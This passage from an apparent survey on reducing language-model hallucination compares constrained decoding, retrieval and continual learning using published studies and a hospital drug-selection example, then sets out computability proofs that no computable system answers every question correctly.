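$$p_{\text{masked}}(Y) = \frac{p(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Since no $Z_t$ is greater than 1, dividing by them cannot lower the probability. In the diabetes example, the model's own probability of writing exactly "metformin" is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. Dividing by $Z_1 = 0.35$ and $Z_2 = 0.75$ gives 0.69, as before. The same formula applies to every permitted false answer, so none becomes less likely either.

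The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also assumes that an answer is correct only if it has the required form, so an unmasked answer such as "The usual choice is metformin" counts as an error.

### When the true answer is missing from the list

If the hospital has not yet added the correct drug to its list, the mask blocks the true answer along with the invented names and malformed text. Only wrong answers remain, so the error rate rises from 70% to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this case from their proof, which requires the rule to permit the true answer.

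The hospital can add "none of these" to the permitted answers, but the model still has to select it. If the model gave it a probability of 0.05 and the permitted false names a total of 0.35, after masking it would produce a false name 87.5% of the time (0.35/0.40) and abstain 12.5%. The option helps only if the model gives it a high probability when it lacks the information to answer or when the true answer is missing from the list.

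### Why masking one token at a time distorts the result

A mask can also change which valid answer the model prefers. Suppose an answer can start with token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4. If the model continued freely, it would reach a valid ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask allows both tokens because each can lead to a valid ending, so the output starts with A 60% of the time. But among the valid outputs that the model would write on its own, the share starting with A is

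$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 14\%$$

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They added a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking used to enforce this grammar, the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000. Özgü and colleagues calculate the effect for a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

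Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The system generates complete outputs without a mask and discards them until one obeys the rule. In the example with A and B, 42% of outputs are valid, so it needs about 2.4 attempts on average. With a strict grammar and long outputs, it might need millions.

Park and colleagues correct the probabilities at each step instead. Let $c(v)$ be the chance that the model would reach a valid ending if it chose token $v$ and continued freely. The corrected probability is

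$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,c(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,c(u)}$$

Ordinary masking uses the same formula but replaces every $c$ above zero with 1. Calculating $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impossible in practice. The ASAp method instead estimates $c$, starting from 1 and improving the estimates after each output. Suppose the first output starts with A, and the software finds that 90% of the probability at the next step belongs to forbidden tokens. It lowers its estimate of $c(A)$ to 0.1, and the probability of A falls from 60% to 0.06/0.46, or 13%. After an output that starts with B, it lowers its estimate of $c(B)$ to 0.9, and the probability of A rises to the correct value of 14%.

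Özgü and colleagues report that sampling methods that rely on these repeated outputs run up to 20 times slower than masking. They instead train a small separate model to predict $c$ from the state of the parser, the half-finished word and the candidate token. It needs 1,000 sample outputs per grammar and takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Averaged over their grammars, the distance from the ideal probabilities was four to five times smaller than with masking.

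Other researchers have tried different compromises. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as versions of one procedure. When the model picks a forbidden token, masking goes back one step, ASAp goes back to the start, and the paper's method goes back a variable distance. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with masking on and rewards it for good complete outputs, so it learns to avoid first tokens that lead to poor endings.

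Most of this research aims to preserve the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025), which deals with code generation, says that if the model assigns one valid program twice the probability of another, the constrained system should also be twice as likely to produce it. This improves accuracy only if the model's relative probabilities are accurate. If the valid ending after A were the true answer and all the valid endings after B were false, the correction would reduce the chance of a true answer from 60% to 14%.

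### What each kind of rule prevents

The table shows what different rules guarantee, assuming that the mask works correctly and the output is complete.

| Rule | What every output has in common | A false output that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | It has the required fields | A "drug" field that contains "metazoril" |
| Permitted names | Every name is on the list | Warfarin as a treatment for diabetes |
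| Knowledge-graph paths | Every link is in the graph | A link that the graph's editors got wrong |
| Programming-language types | Each operation suits its data | A dose calculation that multiplies where it should divide |

A schema specifies the fields and the kind of value each may contain. If a field accepts any text, the schema allows false statements in it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the mask raised the share of valid outputs by more than 36 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

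Lists of names can do more. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, search a database for possible answers to each question and let the model produce only those names. The model does not read the list. It has to choose using its parametric knowledge, and a separator token lets it give several names. They tested the method on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions that they built from YAGO, a curated database of facts. Precision is the share of the model's names that were correct, recall is the share of the correct names that it gave, and F1 combines the two. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent, were:

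| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 32.7 | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| Mask with 3.6 million names | – | – | 35.8 |
| Mask with names retrieved for the question | 50.0 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Even with the retrieved list, half the names were wrong, although all of them were on it. El Hamdani and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer about which teams Lionel Messi has played for. The answer names Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, Barcelona and the Spanish national team. The Spanish team exists and is on the list, but Messi played for Argentina.

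The gain in F1 overstates the drop in factual error because unmasked answers had to match the reference exactly. For example, "marble" counted as wrong when the reference was "Tuckahoe marble". El Hamdani and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much a model knows, argue that such scoring underestimates it. Some improvements were real corrections, though. Asked for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model answered Punjabi without the mask and Hindi, which is correct, with it.

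The test also made the list unusually good. El Hamdani and colleagues generated each question from a relation in the YAGO database, such as "has played for", and gave the search that relation. The search then returned everything YAGO lists as an object of that relation, so the list always included the correct answers. A real system would have to work out the relation from the user's words, and its database might not contain the answer.

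A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A mask can limit the model to chains of links that exist in the graph. El Hamdani and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues that does this with a second model, fine-tuned on paths through the graph. The mask prevents the model from inventing links, but the model can still follow a link that doesn't answer the question, such as a side effect of metformin instead of its use. The graph can also be wrong. For example, Wikidata, from which YAGO takes its facts, lists "independent politician" as the party of some politicians. YAGO's consistency rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's statements, but they can remove true statements and miss false ones.

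Type rules apply to program code, where a type is a kind of data, such as a number or a piece of text. A compiler rejects a program that tries to divide a word by two, but a grammar rule allows it because the line has the right form. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that type rules reduced compiler errors by 74.8% on one set of short programming tasks and 56.0% on another, compared with 9.0% and 4.8% for an ideal grammar rule. Type rules also address calls to methods that don't exist, which are one form of hallucination in code, but a program that compiles can still calculate the wrong result, such as an incorrect dose.

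### Whether format rules harm reasoning

A mask that prevents one error might cause others if it makes the model reason worse. The dispute over whether this happens began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which reports that strict formats can hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification, where the answer is one of a few labels. The order of the fields also matters, because a schema that puts the answer before the explanation makes the model answer before it has reasoned.

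Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Across the six open-weight models, accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect was already present with the instruction alone, and in the other three it appeared only with the mask. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without a mask.

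Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that the mask itself does no harm. They tested eleven open-weight models with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and output format the same. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer 60.7% of the time without a mask and 66.1% with one that required exactly four letters, working from the same written reasoning in both cases. Most of the gains came from rules like this, which exclude impossible answers, and few from format alone. Reasoning inside JSON was still often worse than free reasoning, a difference they also attribute to the prompt.

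Much of the remaining disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in a broken format, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. Suppose that, without a mask, 20% of a model's outputs are correct and valid, 40% are correct but invalid, 20% are wrong but valid, and 20% are wrong and invalid. If masking removes the invalid outputs and keeps the valid ones in the same proportions, 50% will be correct. Accuracy then rises from 20% to 50% under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring but falls from 60% to 50% under Lee and colleagues' scoring.

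A mask can greatly reduce accuracy when its rule fits the task poorly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when a mask made it write in XML, another structured format. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON, because the older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem. Their XML grammar also banned "<" and ">" from the text, so no solution could use them in an inequality.

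Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely and applying the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer in plain text, then reformat the answer in a second pass. This significantly raised accuracy over a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in one pass by turning on the mask only when the model has finished reasoning, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. The rule then doesn't cover the reasoning, which can contain any falsehood, and the mask guarantees only the form of the final answer.

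### A strict instruction without a mask

A study from January 2026 seems to show that strict constraints make models distort facts. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Much of the important work on these topics appeared at conferences, so the models often knew papers that broke the rule. However, the rule was only an instruction in the prompt, as was the JSON format, and Niimi describes no mask. The study is therefore about how models respond to a demand that is hard to meet. The results, as a percentage of 250 references per condition, were:

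| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Real paper with all details correct | 56.0 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 49.2 |

The last row includes conference papers, so it overlaps with the first.

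With reasoning, both models followed the instruction far more often, but they also altered more references. One reference listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an article in an IEEE journal, with an invented issue and page numbers. Such errors are hard to notice because the title and authors are real. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

Niimi concludes that reasoning models sacrifice truth to satisfy constraints. The results support this better for Gemini than for GPT-5.2, which gave more references that were fully correct with reasoning than without. The prompt also required ten articles and a value in every field, so it did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. Niimi recommends that designers allow that answer or define another fallback.

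A mask that allowed only complete records from a catalogue of journal articles would have blocked the false Autoformer reference, because no record pairs that paper with the IEEE journal. A mask for the JSON format would have allowed the reference, because its journal field contains a journal name. A mask that allowed only the names of real journals would also have allowed it, because the IEEE journal exists.

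### When obeying the rule makes an answer true

Let $C$ be the set of outputs that a rule permits for a question, and $T$ the set of true answers. A mask guarantees a true answer only if every output in $C$ is also in $T$. Whether this holds depends on the question as well as the rule. If the catalogue is accurate, every reference that the mask permits is a real journal article. But if the question asks for a famous article on diffusion models, the same mask also permits obscure articles on other subjects.

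A rule that allows only exact quotations from the pump manufacturer's documents would eliminate misquotation, which is one kind of faithfulness error. The model could still quote the two-year warranty from the old manual.

To guarantee a correct answer, the manufacturer would need a different list of permitted codes for each question. When a customer asks for the product code of the P-40, software could look it up and permit only that code. The answer would then be as reliable as the database, but the software would be choosing it instead of the model.

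Nguyen and colleagues call the ideal case an "oracle constraint", which permits only correct answers reached by good reasoning and so gives perfect accuracy. A well-kept database can come close in a bounded domain. For open-ended queries, the constraint would require a procedure that finds the true answers to any question, and that procedure could answer the question without the model.

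## The three methods compared and combined

Constrained decoding can stop a hospital's system from naming a drug that doesn't exist, but it can't supply the facts needed to choose the right drug from those it allows. Retrieval and continual learning can supply those facts, but neither can rule out an invented name. The methods also differ in cost and in how quickly staff can correct a mistake, so engineers often combine them. Hallucination here means factual error, except in the workflow study below, which counts only invented names.

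### What each method can and cannot do

| | Retrieval | Continual learning | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it can make impossible | None | None | Outputs that break the rule |
| Errors it makes rarer | Errors about rare, recent and local facts | Errors about facts in the new training text | None that the rule permits |
| Errors it can add | False statements copied from the store | Loss of older facts | A false answer from the list when the true one is missing |
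| Correcting a fact | Fast: edit the document | Slow: train on many wordings, then retest | Fast: edit the list |
| Withdrawing a fact | Fast, but only from the store | Hard to do and to confirm | Fast: remove it from the list |
| Cost per query | A search and a longer input | Little or none | A check at every token |
| Cost per update | Low | High | Low |
| Can the user check the answer? | Yes, in the cited document | Not without another source | Only that it obeys the rule |

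Of the three methods, only constrained decoding can make an error impossible, because it can mask tokens. Without a mask, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, whatever the model has retrieved or learned. A mask can also lower the total error rate, but it doesn't make any false answer it still allows less likely.

Suppose the hospital stops using a drug. Staff can delete its page from the store within minutes, but a model that learned about the drug in training can still recommend it. Removing the drug's name from the mask's list prevents this. Removing the fact from the weights is harder. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) points out that editing methods that keep new facts in added weights, such as GRACE, accumulate facts without retiring outdated ones. Engineers could delete an outdated entry from GRACE's codebook, but the model would then return to the answer it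 gave before the edit.

Retrieval slows each query and uses up some of the limited space in the model's input, according to *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026). A retrained model answers at its usual speed, but each update takes more work, even with adapters such as LoRA, which cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

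Facts stored in a model's weights are also difficult to trace to a source, which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives as one reason for using retrieval. But a model can accurately quote the wrong passage, so a user who follows a citation has to check both that the quotation matches and that the passage answers the question.

### Direct comparisons of retrieval and training

One of the earliest direct comparisons favoured retrieval by a wide margin. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about US events from August to November 2023, after the tested models' training had ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where random guessing would score 25%.

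| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuning with ten paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Paraphrase fine-tuning and retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning on the articles alone barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases but stayed far below the accuracy with retrieval. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone for all three models. The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the store. On older subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, usually by a smaller margin.

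A more recent comparison found a different ranking. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about events in 2024 that required combining several facts. Mistral 7B answered 27.6% correctly without new information, 32.0% after training on the articles and 65.4% with retrieval. After training on practice questions with answers, it reached 81.3%. The ranking was the same for the other two models.

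The 81.3% figure probably overstates how much the model learned about the events. Yang and colleagues generated the practice and test questions from the same passages, so the practice questions may have covered many of the tested facts. They also added a classifier that could only choose among the four options, so the model never had to write an answer.

Another reason for doubt is that Yang and colleagues trained only adapters in the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a smaller model learned almost no new facts when they trained only those layers. Some of the gain may therefore come from patterns in how the questions were written. Yang and colleagues warn that training on questions and answers can teach a model formats and shortcuts along with facts.

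Both studies tested what models had learned about recent events, but not whether they could track a fact that changed repeatedly. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a test for this from events between January 2024 and October 2025. The title of world's richest person, for example, passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. Different questions covered the holder on a given date, everyone who had held the title in 2024, and a holder from before 2024. Most methods, including ordinary retrieval and several kinds of training, had difficulty, with problems that included forgetting and confusion about which facts held at which time.

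Their own system, Chronos, takes dates into account when it ranks stored facts:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the time between the date of the stored fact and the period in the question, $\tau$ sets how quickly relevance fades, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between similarity and date. Suppose a user asks who was the richest person on August 20, 2025. The answer is Musk, whose record dates from June 8, 2024, 438 days before the date in the question. Ellison's record dates from September 10, 2025, 21 days after the date in the question, so it gets a higher time score even though it was not yet true on August 20.

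The system then arranges the retrieved facts on a timeline, which lets the model infer that Musk still held the title in August. This helps only if the search returns both Musk's record and Ellison's.

### A hybrid that learns the facts it looks up most

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, compared retrieval, weight updates and a hybrid on the same facts. They invented scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature, and put 1,000 queries to Mistral 7B. The hybrid searches for a fact at first, then trains an adapter on the facts that users ask for often. The results, in percent, were:

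| | Accuracy | Accuracy with 15% noise in the store | Accuracy lost on older trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98.6 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Weight updates | 81.0 | – | 12.4 |
| Hybrid | 96.5 | 92.3 | 1.1 |

Retrieval was the most accurate method with a clean store, but its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the store contained noise. If the noise had affected only the 15% of queries whose own passage was wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 84% (98.6% × 0.85). The larger fall suggests that false passages also caused wrong answers to other queries. A store with errors does not meet the assumption in Shi and colleagues' theory that retrieval is an oracle.

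The hybrid handled noise better because it relied less on the retrieved text for facts it had learned. After an update, the model paid much less attention to the passages in its input. This helps when the passages are wrong, but it could do harm when they are right and the learned fact is out of date. *PromptCD* (2026) reports that larger or more heavily trained models are harder to correct with new information in the input. A hybrid that has learned that a warranty lasts two years may therefore keep giving that answer after the warranty page changes.

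Shi and colleagues also argue that learning a fact is cheaper than looking it up many times. Let $C_{\text{infer}}$ be the cost of generating an answer, $C_{\text{query}}$ the cost of a search, and $C_{\text{update}}$ the cost of teaching the model one fact. For $N$ queries about that fact, the total costs are

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{retrieval}} = N\,(C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{query}})$$

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{learning}} = N\,C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{update}}$$

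Learning is cheaper when $N > C_{\text{update}}/C_{\text{query}}$. In the experiment, the hybrid became cheaper than retrieval after about 287 queries. If that figure applied to one fact that users ask about 50 times a year, the update would take nearly six years to recover its cost. If the fact changed before then, the hospital or manufacturer would have to pay for another update.

The saving also depends on skipping the search once the model has learned the fact. In the attention test, however, the model still received retrieved passages after the update, and a system that keeps searching still incurs $C_{\text{query}}$. The formula also leaves out the damage to older knowledge, which someone has to find and repair.

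This is one small experiment, so it provides little evidence about other models or other kinds of facts. The difference between 81.0% and 96.5% is too large to be explained by the random choice of 1,000 queries, but another training run might give different figures. Invented facts also don't contradict anything the model has already learned, whereas a change to an existing warranty would.

The paper also contains careless errors. The sentence describing the noise test breaks off midway, even in the version the AAAI conference published in 2026, so readers can't tell what the noise consisted of. The reference list credits the survey by Huang and colleagues to Rawte, Sheth and Das. These errors don't change the measurements, but they are another reason to wait for a replication.

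### Fewer invented steps in generated workflows

Mohsin and colleagues cite an applied study for their claim about the three remedies, *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024), which tested retrieval on top of fine-tuning. Béchard and Marquez Ayala built a system at the software company ServiceNow that turns a written request into a workflow, a series of steps for software to carry out. A user might ask it to log the date whenever a new issue arrives and copy the issue to another database table. There are tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers can add their own, so a model can easily invent one. They count a step or table as hallucinated if it does not exist.

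They trained a small encoder to match requests with existing steps and tables. The system adds the encoder's suggestions to the request, and a fine-tuned language model writes the workflow in JSON. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without suggestions. The table gives the results on 157 requests written by expert users, without retrieval before the arrow and with retrieval after it.

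| Model size (parameters) | Invented steps, % | Invented tables, % | Overlap with the correct steps (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7 → 7.2 | 19.2 → 4.4 | 0.645 → 0.619 |
| 3 billion | 14.0 → 1.7 | 21.4 → 3.0 | 0.648 → 0.641 |
| 7 billion | 13.7 → 1.9 | 20.6 → 4.2 | 0.669 → 0.672 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0 → 4.0 | 19.4 → 1.6 | 0.662 → 0.667 |

Retrieval removed 86% of the 7-billion-parameter model's invented steps, but the overlap between its steps and the correct ones hardly changed. The model must have replaced many of the invented steps with real but wrong ones, or left them out. Retrieval did help the model choose what should start the workflow, which it got exactly right in 66.4% of cases, up from 54.7%. Only 60 of the requests needed a table, so the differences between model sizes on those requests could be due to chance.

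Béchard and Marquez Ayala then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on workflows from five other deployments, where between 7% and 76% of the steps were missing from the training data. With suggestions, it invented 1.8% of steps and 6.6% of tables. Without them, it invented 42.8% of tables but still only 2.0% of steps. It invented few steps because it fell back on those from its training, but its workflows matched the correct ones less well than with suggestions.

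The 1.8% average also hides a problem with less common steps. In two of the deployments, 13% of the distinct step names the model produced did not exist, even with suggestions.

Some of the remaining errors came from the search. On the 157 requests, the encoder's top 15 suggestions covered only about 74% of the steps needed. In one case it failed to suggest the step for sending a Slack message, so the model used a general notification step instead. Another error came from the model itself. The user asked it to "try" to look up some records and to log any error, but its output did not account for the word "try" and left out the step that handles errors.

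Béchard and Marquez Ayala note that a grammar could ensure that every step exists but could not determine which steps to include. A mask would have allowed the general notification step, for example, because that step exists. Their product also checks the finished workflow and warns the user about any step that does not exist. They do not claim to have eliminated the risk of harm from hallucination.

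They trained the encoder and the language model separately and left joint training to future research. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that both approaches improved answers to questions by about the same amount but required different amounts of computation. The later workflow system in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) still uses retrieval to supply the names of steps, tables and columns. The available steps vary between installations, so training one model on a fixed list would not be enough.

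### One request through a combined system

Suppose a hospital has changed the drug it normally gives to prevent blood clots after a hip replacement from enoxaparin to apixaban. A nurse asks the hospital's system which drug to give after a "THR", meaning a total hip replacement. The system uses all three methods:

1. Engineers have trained the model on the hospital's abbreviations, so it expands "THR" before it searches. Without this training, the search might miss the right page.
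2. The search returns the current policy, which names apixaban. Without the policy, the model might have answered enoxaparin from memory.
3. The mask permits only the drugs on the hospital's list and "ask a pharmacist". It blocks "apixaparin", an invented blend of the two names.

The mask would not have blocked enoxaparin, because the hospital still uses it for other patients. Preventing that error depends on the search retrieving the policy and the model following it.

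The hospital also has to keep the three parts consistent. If it changes the policy before it adds apixaban to the list, the mask will block the correct answer. If engineers trained the model on the old policy, it might keep answering enoxaparin even with the new page in its input. It is therefore safer to train the model on things that rarely change, such as abbreviations, and put changing facts in the store. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) proposes another kind of hybrid, which retrieves stored gradients instead of passages so that changes to the weights do not build up.

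Now suppose the patient already takes warfarin, another drug that prevents clots. The policy requires a pharmacist to choose the drug for such patients, but the search did not return the passage containing this exception. The system answers "apixaban". The model interpreted the abbreviation correctly, the retrieved passage supports the answer, and the drug is on the list, so the error passes all three layers.

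The hospital could add a rule that permits only the answer "ask a pharmacist" when the patient's record includes warfarin. This would block the error if the record is complete and someone has anticipated the exception. Questions with false premises can get through in a similar way, and Haque and colleagues recommend checking for them before the search.

A mistake in a source that all the layers share is even harder to catch. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong without any of the three methods, and that each method independently catches 90% of errors, so that only 0.1 wrong answers per 1,000 remain. But if two of the 100 errors come from a mistake in the policy, and engineers used that policy for the store, the training text and the list, none of the methods will catch those two. About 2.1 wrong answers per 1,000 then remain, nearly all of them from the faulty policy.

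## The proof that no computable system answers every question correctly

The hospital and the pump manufacturer can always remove another error by correcting a document, retraining the model or tightening a rule. Several papers claim to prove that such fixes can never remove every error if users may ask anything. The proofs use computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out. In these proofs, a hallucination is any output that differs from the correct answer, including "I don't know" when a definite answer exists.

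### Four premises

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, rest their argument on four premises:

1. The system is a computable function. Some program works out its answer to every question in a finite number of steps. The model's design, training method and prompt do not matter.
2. The truth can be any computable function, and it gives each question exactly one correct answer.
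3. The system must answer every question.
4. The questions are unlimited. Every finite string of characters counts as a question, so there are infinitely many.

The proof assumes generous training conditions, in which engineers can give the model as many examples as they like and every example is correct. The model after $j$ examples is written $h^{[j]}$, and each such version is called a state. A model is defined as hallucinating if every one of its states is wrong about at least one question, so a single state that is right about every question would be enough to avoid hallucination. The question is whether some fixed training procedure could always reach such a state, whatever the correct answers are.

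### The diagonal table

Their answer is no, and the proof uses diagonalisation, a technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the states of all the models under study in one list, $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \hat h_2, \dots$, and all the questions in another, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Suppose that the answers are whole numbers and that the table of answers begins like this:

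| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State $\hat h_0$ | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| State $\hat h_1$ | 2 | **0** | 1 |
| State $\hat h_2$ | 0 | 2 | **2** |
| Truth A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Truth B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Truth A's answer to each $s_i$ is the number on the diagonal (in bold) plus 1. State $\hat h_0$ is then wrong about $s_0$, state $\hat h_1$ about $s_1$, and so on, so no state in the list is right about everything. Truth A is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to $s_i$ by running state $\hat h_i$ on it and adding 1.

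Several models with infinitely many states each still fit in one list. State $j$ of model $i$ goes in position $(i+j)(i+j+1)/2 + j$. The list starts with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example, and model 2 untrained.

The construction fixes every answer in a state's training data before it reaches the question on which it contradicts that state. This is because a state with $j$ examples is trained only on the answers to $s_0$ through $s_{j-1}$, and its position in the list is at least $j$. The construction is therefore not circular, even though a trained state depends on the true answers, which in turn depend on the state's answers.

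The proof needs a program that can produce the list. Such a program exists for all models that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. According to Xu and colleagues, this includes every current language model. But no program can list all computable functions that always finish. If one could, Truth A would be on the list at some position $n$ and would have to differ from itself on $s_n$. Mohsin and colleagues overlook this when they write that a program can list all computable models because the models are countable. Their theorem still holds because it assumes a set that a program can list.

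Xu and colleagues cover every computable model by taking the models one at a time. The states of a single model always form a list, so there is some computable truth for which that model gets at least one question wrong. This truth may differ from model to model. No computable truth can make every model fail, because the program that computes it would answer every question correctly.

### From one error to infinitely many

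Truth A guarantees only one error per state, but Truth B guarantees infinitely many. Under Truth B, the correct answer to each question $s_i$ is the smallest number that none of the states $\hat h_0$ to $\hat h_i$ gave as its answer to $s_i$. For example, state $\hat h_0$ answered 1 to $s_1$, which is correct under Truth A but wrong under Truth B. State $\hat h_k$ is therefore wrong about $s_k$ and every later question under Truth B, so it is right about only finitely many questions.

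Truth B requires an unlimited number of possible answers. If the only answers are yes and no, and one state outputs yes and another outputs no, the truth cannot differ from both. We can still define the truth to differ from one state on each question, taking the states in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each state recurs infinitely often in this order, so each has infinitely many errors.

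Mohsin and colleagues try to do this with a formula. On question $s_k$, their truth contradicts the state with index

$$i_k = k \bmod (k+1)$$

which is the remainder after dividing $k$ by $k+1$. Since $k$ is smaller than $k+1$, the remainder is always $k$ itself: 0 mod 1 is 0, 1 mod 2 is 1, and 2 mod 3 is 2. Their truth therefore contradicts each state on only one question, exactly as Truth A does. The theorem they state is correct, and the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 would repair the proof, but the proof as they wrote it does not establish infinitely many errors.

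### The halting problem

Truths A and B are constructed only to contradict particular models, but the halting problem supplies a truth that does not depend on any model. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a given program will stop on a given input. If a program H could, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D reads the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H predicts a stop, and stops if H predicts that the program runs forever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

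Mohsin and colleagues use this result to prove that a model forced to answer yes or no gets infinitely many halting questions wrong. If it got only 1,000 wrong, an engineer could put the correct answers to those 1,000 in a table and use the model for all the others. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Choosing answers at random does not help. Shi and colleagues consider a model that assigns probabilities to the answers "stops" and "runs forever" for each program. If the correct answer had a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs, a computer could also solve the halting problem by taking the more likely answer each time and using a table for the exceptions.

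Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, points out that classical results of this kind already settle the case where a system must always answer yes or no. They apply to any program, with or without a neural network. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, extend the diagonal argument to prove that there is a single fixed truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs.

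The theorem rules out a single program that answers every halting question correctly, but it does not mean that a model must fail on any particular one. Many programs obviously stop, and a table can hold the correct answers to any finite number of halting questions. Mohsin and colleagues note that users do ask whether a loop in their code will end, but most loops that people write may be easy to judge.

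Some infinite sets of questions have a program that answers them all. Imamura gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the number of steps needed to decide whether such a statement is true grows at least as fast as $2^{2^{cn}}$, where $n$ is the length of the statement and $c$ is a positive constant. A model that runs in polynomial time will therefore get some long statements wrong, even though a slower program could get them right.

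They also looked for such limits in experiments between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked five models, including GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made from the letters "a" and "b". All five failed at length seven, where the complete list has only 128 strings. The models also did not reliably return the fifth character of 256-character strings. A few lines of code solve both tasks, which are far from the limits of computation, so the failures show weaknesses in what those models had learned. Suzuki and colleagues argue more generally that diagonal arguments cannot explain the errors people meet in practice.

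### Updated weights and output rules

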